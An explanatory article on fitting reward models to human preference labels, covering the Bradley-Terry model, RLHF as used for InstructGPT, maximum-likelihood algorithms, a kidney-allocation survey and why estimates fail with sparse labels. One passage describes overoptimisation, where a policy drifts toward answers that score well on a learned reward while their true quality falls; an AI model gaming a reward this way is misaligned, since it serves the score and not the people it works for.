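# Learning reward and preference weights from human labels, and the limits of frequency-based estimation

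## What is learned when a reward is fitted to human labels?

Preference learning is a family of statistical methods that turn choices between options into numbers. A person sees two options, such as two answers from a chatbot or two patients who need the same kidney, and picks one. Fitting a statistical model to many such choices gives each option a score, with higher scores for the options people tended to pick. Food technologists compare recipes this way, and Elo chess ratings come from a closely related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers fit a model to human choices and then train a system to produce whatever the model scores highly.

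A preference label records which of two options, shown together, a person chose, and a labeller is a person who gives such labels. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each answer a number meant to reflect human preference. The policy is the system that produces the answers and learns to get a high reward. The fitted reward model predicts which of two options people similar to the labellers would pick, and how reliably they would pick it.

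### From one label to a trained system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The chatbot writes two answers. One describes the scattering of light accurately and at length. The other is shorter and describes blue light bouncing around. A labeller picks the shorter one. This adds a row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The row doesn't record whether the labeller liked the brevity, the simple words or the image of bouncing light.

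Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected rows like this one to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and, to speed up the work, had each one rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yields many labels. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

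Ouyang and colleagues then built the reward model from a language model. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training raises the number for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one across many pairs, so a single label changes the model very little.

The last step is to train the policy further. Ouyang and colleagues had already trained it to imitate answers that labellers wrote. Now it writes its own answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers don't judge any answers at this stage, so the person who preferred the short account of the sky affects the policy only through that label's effect on the reward model.

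The score alone makes a poor target, because a policy can drift into kinds of answer that no labeller ever saw and that happen to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy earns

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives this answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. If β = 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, it loses 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 points of reward. An answer whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models,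 so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. It is meant to limit overoptimisation, which is training a policy so hard on an estimated reward that its true quality falls.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure had fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, who agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

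### Why people compare and do not grade

Training a reward on marks out of ten is difficult because different people use the scale differently, and the same person may use it differently in the morning and the afternoon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Labellers in the study watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds over the average pair. With 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula.

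Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons suit the reward model as well as they suit the people giving the labels. On tasks with a known true reward, they fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the true total rewards. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The stronger reason to use comparisons is therefore that they suit people.

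Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, a review by one of the two statisticians the standard model is named after, recommends comparisons for experiments that have no natural measuring scale. His interest came from tests of taste and smell, where a judge's senses tire quickly and two samples at a time are enough. With text, judging is also far easier than writing, which is the reason Lambert gives first in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture from his course on RLHF. Someone who could not write a good proof or poem can often tell which of two is better.

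A comparison does not record how much better the winner was, though some labelling screens let people rate this. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's early Claude models, whose labellers rated each pair on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. But he reports that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

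### The Bradley-Terry model

Scores predict choices only with an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores. (Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement.) If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) )

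The model predicts a probability of 0.50 when the gap in score is 0, 0.73 when it is 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1), and 0.95 when it is 3 (odds of about 20 to 1). The first point of the gap raises the probability by 23 percentage points, and the next two together raise it by only 22. A large gap therefore means that the choice is predictable, but people may not care much about it.

Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, because the top and bottom of the fraction both grow by a factor of exp(5), which cancels. The same is true of any other constant and any number of answers to the prompt. Labels therefore determine the differences between scores but not their overall level. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can also differ between prompts, so a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a piece of computer code is no evidence that the poem is better. This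 does no harm when the policy trains, because training also compares answers to the same prompt. Researchers choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their labellers had written scored 0 on average. Multiplying the scores, however, does change the probabilities. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the labels can be used to distinguish the two scales.

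The Bradley-Terry model makes a strong assumption about preferences. Ten options make 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters (ten scores, less one because the zero point is arbitrary). It needs so few because it assumes that odds multiply, a rule that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces to an argument from 1955. If people choose A over B at 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, then under the model they must choose A over C at 6 to 1. The model therefore cannot fit a crowd whose preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

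Bradley, after long experience with food and consumer tests, reported that the model usually fits real choices well, and that when it fails, one of the items often has some characteristic that the others lack. This is mildly worrying for language models, because their answers differ from one another in far more ways than four variants of a packaged food do. Christiano and colleagues addressed a different weakness. In the plain model, the chance that a person picks the lower-scored item shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores widens, but tired people press the wrong button however wide the gap is. They therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which means that no predicted probability can rise above 0.95.

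### Observed shares and likelihood

The frequency estimate of a choice probability is the observed share of choices, which can be computed without a model. If ten labellers compare A with B and seven choose A, the estimated probability of choosing A is 0.7.

Maximum likelihood is another way to estimate the scores. The likelihood of a set of scores is the probability that the model, given those scores, would have assigned to the labels people gave. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of scores that maximises this probability. For the ten labels above, a predicted probability of 0.5 gives the observed sequence of choices a likelihood of about 0.0010, and 0.9 gives about 0.0005. The best value is 0.7, which gives about 0.0022, so the two estimates agree for a single pair. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes maximum likelihood as the common way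 to learn a reward from preferences and cites a dozen works that use it. In machine-learning papers, it usually appears as minimising the "cross-entropy loss", which is equivalent to maximising the likelihood.

With more than two options, the frequency and maximum-likelihood estimates can differ. Bradley analyzes a taste test of four variants of one product. Tasters chose variant 2 over variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, so the frequency estimate is 0.80. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.83, because variant 2's score also depends on its results against variants 3 and 4. Nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4, so that pair has no frequency estimate. The fitted scores still imply a probability of about 0.62 that a taster would choose variant 3, based entirely on how each did against the other two variants and on the rule that odds multiply. Bradley tested the model on these data and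 found no reason to doubt it.

### Scores, feature weights and networks

The taste test estimates one score per option. This works well for recipes and chess players because there are few of them and each appears repeatedly, but the scores give no information about a fifth recipe that wasn't in the test.

The second thing people estimate is a set of feature weights. An option's score is the sum of its attributes, such as the length of an answer or the age of a patient, each multiplied by its weight. A. Springall developed this version of the Bradley-Terry model, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose people choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and the fitted weight on age is −0.05 per year. If the patients are 30 and 50 years old and otherwise identical, the younger scores one point higher, and the model predicts that 73% of choices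 go to the younger. The weights can be used to score any patient whose attributes are recorded, and a reader can inspect them and object, but they leave out any attribute that nobody thought to list.

A neural network over text needs no list of named attributes. It takes in the prompt and the answer and returns a score, so it will score any text, including text unlike anything a labeller has seen. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. None of these represents length or politeness in the way that Springall's weights represent named attributes. If the labellers tended to prefer short answers, that preference is encoded somewhere among the 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, the single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's culture and the layout of the labelling screen.

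### Where the method came from

The idea dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure things for which there is no ruler, such as the excellence of handwriting. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* assumes that the same specimen seems a little better on one viewing and a little worse on another, with the impressions spread in a bell curve. Thurstone used the share of occasions on which one specimen was judged better than another to calculate the distance between them on a scale, whose zero was arbitrary here too. Two years later the mathematician Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, used maximum likelihood to compute the strengths of chess players from tournament results. His formula is now named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952 and tried it on two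 tasters' opinions of roast pork from pigs on different diets. Statisticians overlooked Zermelo's paper until the mid-1960s, according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001). Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model differ mathematically, but Hamilton and colleagues note that they usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data.

Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, and explained their reward by comparing it to Elo points in chess. Ouyang and colleagues then applied it to InstructGPT, a language model that took nearly every kind of instruction. Developers have since come to rely on automatic checks as well, and Lambert's lecture describes when they use each method. If an answer is right or wrong, as with a sum or a program that must pass its tests, a check can supply the reward without human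 preferences. They use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

The two overlap, because a check can also produce preference labels, for instance by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows an instruction to write in lower case with one that ignores it. Lambert reports that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than pairs that a person has judged for quality. AI systems can also do the judging, and he leaves the right balance between human and AI feedback as an open question. He describes the collection of preference data as the most opaque part of the process, with very few open models released alongside both their human labels and an account of how the developers gathered them.

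## How does maximum likelihood turn counts of choices into weights?

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the labels takes only arithmetic on counts. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Three imaginary patients, a, b and c, need a kidney, and for each pair 100 people say who should get it. They choose a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. The fitted values are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c.

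These values are exponentials of scores. If r(a) is a's score, then s(a) = exp(r(a)) is what Zermelo called the "playing strength" of a chess player, and the model becomes

P(a over b) = s(a) / ( s(a) + s(b) )

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so only the ratios between strengths matter, and Freedman and colleagues could set a's strength to 1.

### The peak of the likelihood

If the labels are independent of one another, their joint probability is a product of 300 terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its peak:

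ℓ = 63 ln P(a over b) + 37 ln P(b over a) + 72 ln P(a over c) + 28 ln P(c over a) + 58 ln P(b over c) + 42 ln P(c over b)

Now raise a's score slightly and leave the other two alone. Each label in which a beat b becomes more probable, and its logarithm grows at the rate 1 − P(a over b). Each label in which a lost to b becomes less probable, and its logarithm falls at the rate P(a over b). The first two terms together therefore change at the rate

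63 · (1 − P(a over b)) − 37 · P(a over b) = 63 − 100 · P(a over b)

The comparisons with c add 72 − 100 · P(a over c) in the same way. At the peak a small change in a's score makes no difference, so the two rates must sum to zero:

100 · P(a over b) + 100 · P(a over c) = 63 + 72 = 135

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number of wins a had. The same steps work for any option in any dataset. If W(i) is the number of times labellers chose option i, and n(i, j) is the number of times they compared i with j, then at the peak

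W(i) = Σⱼ n(i, j) · P(i over j)

Maximum likelihood picks the scores at which every option's predicted number of wins equals its observed number. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits this result to Fienberg, in 1979. The log-likelihood is concave, so any scores that meet this condition maximize it.

Freedman and colleagues' fit passes the check. With one more decimal place than they print, the strengths are 1, 0.571 and 0.402, and they give these predictions:

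| Choice | Observed, out of 100 | Predicted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 63 | 63.7 |
| a over c | 72 | 71.3 |
| b over c | 58 | 58.7 |

The fit predicts 63.7 + 71.3 = 135 wins for patient a, 36.3 + 58.7 = 95 for b and 28.7 + 41.3 = 70 for c, which match the observed totals exactly. But each individual frequency is off by 0.7. Because a's strength is fixed at 1, the model has only two free parameters, and it can match all three frequencies only if the odds multiply. The observed odds are 1.70 to 1 for a over b and 1.38 to 1 for b over c, which would imply 2.35 to 1 for a over c, but the observed odds for a over c are 2.57 to 1. The fit therefore predicts slightly too many wins for a over b and slightly too few for a over c, and the two errors cancel in a's total.

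An option's score depends on the strength of its rivals as well as its number of wins. An option that wins 60 of 100 comparisons against strong rivals gets a higher score than one that wins 60 of 100 against weak rivals, because a higher score is needed to predict 60 wins against the strong ones. If labellers compare every pair equally often, ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

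It also follows that the fitted scores depend only on the win totals and the number of times each pair met. Hamilton and colleagues describe a swap that shows this, which reverses one win of a over b, one of b over c and one of c over a. Each option loses one win and gains another, so the totals and the scores stay the same.

Enough of these swaps can produce a very different set of opinions. Suppose people chose b over a 65 times in 100, c over b 70 times, and a over c every time. The totals are still 135, 95 and 70, so the fitted strengths are still 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40. The model predicts that 64% of people would choose a over b, when only 35% did. It also gives a clear ranking of the three patients, although the crowd's preferences run in a circle. The scores alone would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to compare the predicted and observed shares for each pair.

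### Climbing to the peak

No formula gives the strengths directly, because each one depends on all the others. Zermelo's method is to guess and correct. Start with any positive strengths, work out how many wins they predict for each option, and multiply each strength by its observed wins divided by its predicted wins. Written out, the new strength is

s(i) ← W(i) / Σⱼ [ n(i, j) / ( s(i) + s(j) ) ]

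with the old strengths on the right-hand side.

All three patients start with a strength of 1, so each has an even chance against the other two and is predicted to win 100 times. Each round multiplies a patient's strength by actual wins divided by predicted wins. Patient a won 135 times, so a's strength becomes 1.35, while b's becomes 0.95 and c's 0.70. Dividing all three by 1.35 gives 1.00, 0.70 and 0.52. These strengths are proportional to the raw win totals. They are still too close together, because the predicted total for a is only about 125 wins. The second round multiplies a's strength by 135/124.5, b's by 95/98.9 and c's by 70/76.6, which spreads them out further.

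| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the corrections never lower the likelihood. Each round is equivalent to building a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current guess and lies below it everywhere else, then moving to that function's peak. The log-likelihood at the new point is at least as high as the simpler function there, so it cannot have fallen. Hunter shows that the method reaches the unique maximum from any starting point, provided that the options can't be split into two groups, one of which never beats the other. If they can be split this way, some estimates go to infinity.

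The method can be slow on large datasets. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equation into a different update, which uses the results of individual pairings where Zermelo's uses win totals. If w(i, j) is the number of times labellers chose i over j, the new update is

s(i) ← Σⱼ [ w(i, j) · s(j) / ( s(i) + s(j) ) ] / Σⱼ [ w(j, i) / ( s(i) + s(j) ) ]

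Newman found his method faster than Zermelo's on every dataset he tried, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. On the three patients, it reaches 1.00, 0.56 and 0.40 after two rounds. However, it needs to update the strengths one at a time, using the latest values of the others. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that updating them all at once can make Newman's method diverge when the options fall into two groups and nearly all comparisons are between the groups. Zermelo's method is less sensitive to this. When both methods converge, they give the same estimate and differ only in computing time.

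### Weights on features

Chatbot answers are seldom compared often enough to estimate a separate strength for each. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, as having about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers, so each answer appears in only one comparison. A single win or loss is little evidence of an answer's strength. The labels become useful when the answers' scores depend on shared parameters, because a comparison between two answers then also affects the scores of others.

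With feature weights, the shared parameters are one weight per attribute. If x₁(i), x₂(i) and so on are the attributes of option i, its score is

r(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …

and the gap between two scores depends only on how their attributes differ:

log-odds of i over j = β₁( x₁(i) − x₁(j) ) + β₂( x₂(i) − x₂(j) ) + …

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. The outcome is whether the labeller chose i, and the inputs are the differences between the two options' features. There is no constant term because two options with identical features should split the choices evenly. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, which introduces a software package for this purpose, notes that ordinary regression software can also fit the weights.

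The win-matching rule carries over to features. Setting the derivative with respect to one weight to zero shows that the total of that feature over all the chosen options must equal the total the model predicts. For a yes-or-no feature such as "over 65", the model must predict the right number of choices that went to patients over 65, but it no longer has to match each patient's number of wins. The plain Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every option has its own yes-or-no feature, so matching features is the same as matching wins.

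A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a network but keeps the likelihood. For each label, training reduces

−ln P(chosen over rejected) = ln( 1 + exp( −( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) ) )

Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a force equal to one minus the probability the model had given the chosen answer. The force is 0.05 if that probability was 0.95, and 0.95 if it was 0.05, so surprising labels change the network most. Fang and colleagues note that Elo ratings move by the same rule after each game of chess. This is why beating a much stronger player earns so many points.

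Each of the network's parameters affects many answers, so the fit need not match any single answer's win total. A similar matching rule still holds for the last step, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. At an exact optimum, each feature's total over the chosen answers would equal the total the model predicts. But these features have no names, so a developer can't check them against a list of things that ought to matter.

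### Eight kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues used feature weights in kidney exchange, where such a list was possible. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm matches patients to donors using weights that favour some patients over others. Committees usually set these weights, but the researchers wanted to see whether they could come from the public.

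Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The corresponding counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. The next attribute, having dependents, was far behind at 18 and 5, so the researchers kept the first three. The survey had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated its count. The researchers also suspect that more people would have wanted to consider a criminal record if asked about it directly.

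Each attribute had two possible values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 labels. The whole survey took seven minutes on average. Half the people saw each pair in the reverse order on the screen, in case position affected their choices.

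The researchers fitted two models to the labels. The direct fit gave each profile its own strength, with seven free parameters. The attribute-based fit used three weights, plus a random error term for each profile to account for anything not explained by the attributes.

| Profile | Share of comparisons won | Direct strength | Attribute-based strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
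| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column corrects what appears to be an error in the published table. Adding scores means multiplying strengths, so the strength for a young heavy drinker with cancer should be the strength for drinking alone times the strength for cancer alone, or 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038. The published table has 0.089 in that row. It lists the profiles by popularity, but its attribute-based values multiply correctly only if they are assigned to the profiles in order of ID number, as shown here, or if two entries are exchanged.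 Exchanging two entries would make cancer count for more than heavy drinking, whereas the win shares suggest the opposite. The share of about 63% is also a reconstruction, based on the requirement that the eight shares add up to 400%. With the values shown here, both methods rank the patients identically.

The direct strengths satisfy the win-matching rule. They give the top profile an 81% chance of beating the second, 91% against the third, and so on up to 99.7% against the last. These chances average 94.0%, which is the share of comparisons the top profile won. The three attribute weights alone predict 92.8%, because fitting them doesn't require matching each profile's wins.

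On the log-odds scale, the weights are −2.42 for being 70 instead of 30, −2.03 for heavy drinking and −1.23 for cancer. The model predicts that 92% of people would choose the younger of two patients who differ only in age. It multiplies a patient's strength by 0.29 for cancer, regardless of age or drinking. In the direct fit, the factor is 0.24 for a young light drinker and for an old heavy drinker, and a little over a third for the other two combinations of age and drinking. Adding up three weights is a fair approximation for these eight patients, but it misses some real variation.

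The matching algorithm then used the direct strengths, but only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, regardless of their profiles. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total strength. Freedman and colleagues thought the strengths should not decide between saving one patient and saving two, because nobody in the survey had faced that choice.

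They compared this version with the standard algorithm in 20 five-year simulations. Both matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match.

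The top strength is more than four times the second. That ratio reflects how predictable the choice was, and Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second. To test whether the size of the gaps mattered, they replaced the strengths with evenly spaced weights in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993 in steps of 0.001, and the matches barely changed.

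The direct strengths and the evenly spaced weights can favour different choices. Suppose the algorithm can save either the first and last patients on the list or the second and third. The direct strengths favour the first pair by 1.003 to 0.339, while the evenly spaced weights favour the second by 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulations. That finding may not extend beyond tie-breaking, and it doesn't carry over to RLHF, where training balances reward against the KL penalty. There, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

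### What the weights leave out

A label records only the choice, so the survey could not show how participants reached their decisions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public how they make such decisions. Each participant discussed which attributes of a kidney patient should count, then talked through three choices, each between two patients. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier kidney study.

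Keswani and colleagues gave interview participants five descriptions of how a person might decide. Many said the closest to what they did was giving each attribute a weight and adding them up, and a few had counted points for each patient. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say which attributes mattered more and not by how much.

Their reasoning was also more complicated than adding up attributes. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute before counting it. One saw no moral difference between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two, since losing a parent is terrible for any child. The interviewers had told participants that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. For others, the importance of one attribute depended on another. For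 example, having children mattered only if the children were young.

A researcher could handle some of this by changing the features. They could replace the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, or add a feature that is present only when a patient has young children, and logistic regression would fit a weight to it as before. But the researcher has to know that the feature is needed, and could not have learned this from the earlier survey. It included only two ages, 30 and 70, so the researcher cannot tell from its data whether people's concern about age rises steadily or starts abruptly at 65.

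Other habits don't fit any list of features. Several participants ignored small differences. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life if the two waiting times differ by two years or less, and otherwise chooses the patient who has waited longer. Patient A has waited no time and would gain 12 years, B has waited two years and would gain 11, and C has waited four years and would gain 10. This person picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, whatever features go into them.

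A weight also merges different reasons for the same choice. Some participants counted past drinking or smoking against a patient because it suggested the new kidney would be damaged too. Others counted it because they thought people should answer for what they had done. The two groups would give the same labels on the survey's heavy drinkers, but they might disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years. Keswani and colleagues conclude that models should represent people individually and use richer rules than a weighted sum. Separate weights for each person would still merge that person's own reasons.

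The interviews can't show how much accuracy a weighted sum would lose, because three choices per person are too few to fit and test a model. People's accounts of their reasoning may also differ from what drives their choices. The eight-profile study suggests that the loss can be small when the attributes are few and simple.

Both kinds of model assume, though, that preferences are settled. Six of the 20 participants were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then counted them as a sign of quality of life. A weight fitted to this person's labels would average their views from the start and end of the conversation.

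## Why does the estimate fail when a case has few labels?

Each pair of patients in the kidney survey had 289 labels. Most pairs in the preference datasets used to train language models have only one, and maximum likelihood can then make the gap between two scores infinite.

For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry model can match the observed frequency exactly. If labellers chose A over B in a share f of the labels, the estimated gap is the log-odds, ln( f / (1 − f) ). Seven choices of A out of ten give a gap of 0.85, eight give 1.39 and nine give 2.20. Ten out of ten make the estimate infinite, because no finite gap gives a probability of 1.

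### The standard error of a score gap

The observed share varies from one sample of labellers to the next. If the true probability of choosing A is p, the share from n labels has a standard deviation of √( p(1 − p)/n ). The log-odds curve has a slope of 1/( p(1 − p) ) at p, so a small error in the share becomes an error in the gap that is larger by this factor. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the gap:

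1 / √( n · p(1 − p) )

The quantity under the root is the statistical information that n labels hold about the gap. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, build their confidence intervals from it. For a true gap of 1, where p is 0.73, it gives these results:

| Labels | Standard error | Where 95% of estimates should fall | The same range as probabilities | Chance that all labels agree |
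|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not meaningful | always infinite | 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.40 to 2.40 | 0.40 to 0.92 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 0.64 to 0.81 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 0.70 to 0.76 | negligible |

The formula is an approximation that works when n is large. For one label it gives 2.3, which is meaningless because the estimate is then always plus or minus infinity. Ten labels aren't enough to tell reliably which option people prefer, and making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many labels.

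Larger gaps are harder to estimate. If the true gap is 3, labellers choose the better option 95% of the time, and reaching the same precision takes more than four times as many labels. With only ten labels, there is a more than 60% chance that they all agree, which makes the estimate infinite.

### The rule of three

Unanimous labels do hold some information. Suppose labellers chose A every time in n labels, and the true rate of choosing B is r. The chance of never seeing B is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the labels leave reasonably plausible:

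r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because −ln 0.05 is almost 3. After 100 unanimous labels for A, up to 3% of people might still choose B, so the gap is probably at least 3.5. After ten, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% and a gap of at least 1.05. After one, the limit is 95%, so it's still plausible that nearly everyone prefers B.

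The labels therefore set a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap goes to infinity, because every increase in the gap makes unanimous labels slightly more probable.

The same rule applies to cases missing from the data. A type of request that never appears in a random sample of 33,000 prompts, about the number used for InstructGPT's reward model, could still make up one request in 11,000. At that rate, a service handling a million requests a day would receive about 90 of them.

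### Ford's condition

With more than two options, the estimate can be finite even if some pairs were never compared or always had the same winner, because comparisons with other options can make up for them. In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. proved that this works exactly when, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other at least once. Hunter's method needs the same condition.

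Here are two small comparison graphs, with each arrow pointing from the winner to the loser:

```
Meets the condition         Fails the condition

   A ────→ B                   A ────→ B
   ↑       │                   │       │
   │       ↓                   ↓       ↓
   D ←──── C                   D ←──── C
```

The two graphs contain the same four comparisons and differ in only one label, the result between A and D. In the graph on the left, every option has one win and one loss, so the maximum-likelihood estimate gives all four the same score. In the graph on the right, A beats D, and the order A, B, C, D is consistent with every result. Widening the gaps between scores then always raises the likelihood, so the gaps go to infinity and the estimate gives a lower-ranked option no chance of beating a higher-ranked one.

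*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a way to tell which predictions are affected, using a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for each result. If chains of arrows lead from i to j and back, the fitted probability of i over j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only from i to j, the fitted probability is 1. If no chain leads in either direction, the data do not constrain the probability at all. For example, if A and B have each beaten C once and there are no other results, both score infinitely higher than C, and any probability of A over B fits equally well.

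The estimate can be infinite even when comparisons link every option to the others. Linking N options takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and using exactly that many leaves no loops. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses graphs like this to reduce the number of calls to an AI judge. Without a loop, the results can never contradict one another, so some order always fits them perfectly and the estimate is always infinite. The method therefore needs a penalty on large scores to produce a finite estimate.

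When an estimate is infinite, software may still print a finite score. The program moves towards infinity until it reaches its limit on the number of steps, then prints a large score that depends on where it stopped. Han and colleagues avoided this in an analysis of men's professional tennis in 2017 by removing players who had never won or never lost, which left 203 players. Removing them makes the remaining estimates finite, but a newcomer who won their only match gets no estimate.

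### How sparse a comparison graph can be

Suppose there are n options and each pair has the same probability of being compared. If this probability is below about (ln n)/n, some options will probably have no comparisons, and no method can place them relative to the others. For 1,000 options, this threshold is about seven comparisons per option. Han and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at the threshold, with all options equally good, and none gave a finite estimate.

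In simulations of smaller datasets with 100 options and about ten comparisons per option, Ford's condition failed 70% of the time when all options were equally strong, and 96% of the time when the strongest was ten times as strong as the weakest. With about 21 comparisons per option, these rates fell to 0.3% and 7%. But when the strongest option was 100 times as strong as the weakest, the condition still failed 48% of the time with about 21 comparisons per option. A wider range of strength makes failure more likely because the weakest options rarely win a comparison.

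A finite estimate can still be inaccurate. Han and colleagues proved that the largest error among n options shrinks towards zero as n grows, provided the probability of comparing each pair is at least (ln n)³/n. For 1,000 options, that is about 330 comparisons per option. In their simulations with that many comparisons, the worst estimated strength was off by 48% on average. With 15,000 options and 889 comparisons per option, it was off by 32%. Fang and colleagues report that later proofs lowered the requirement to a constant multiple of (ln n)/n, where only the constant could be lowered further.

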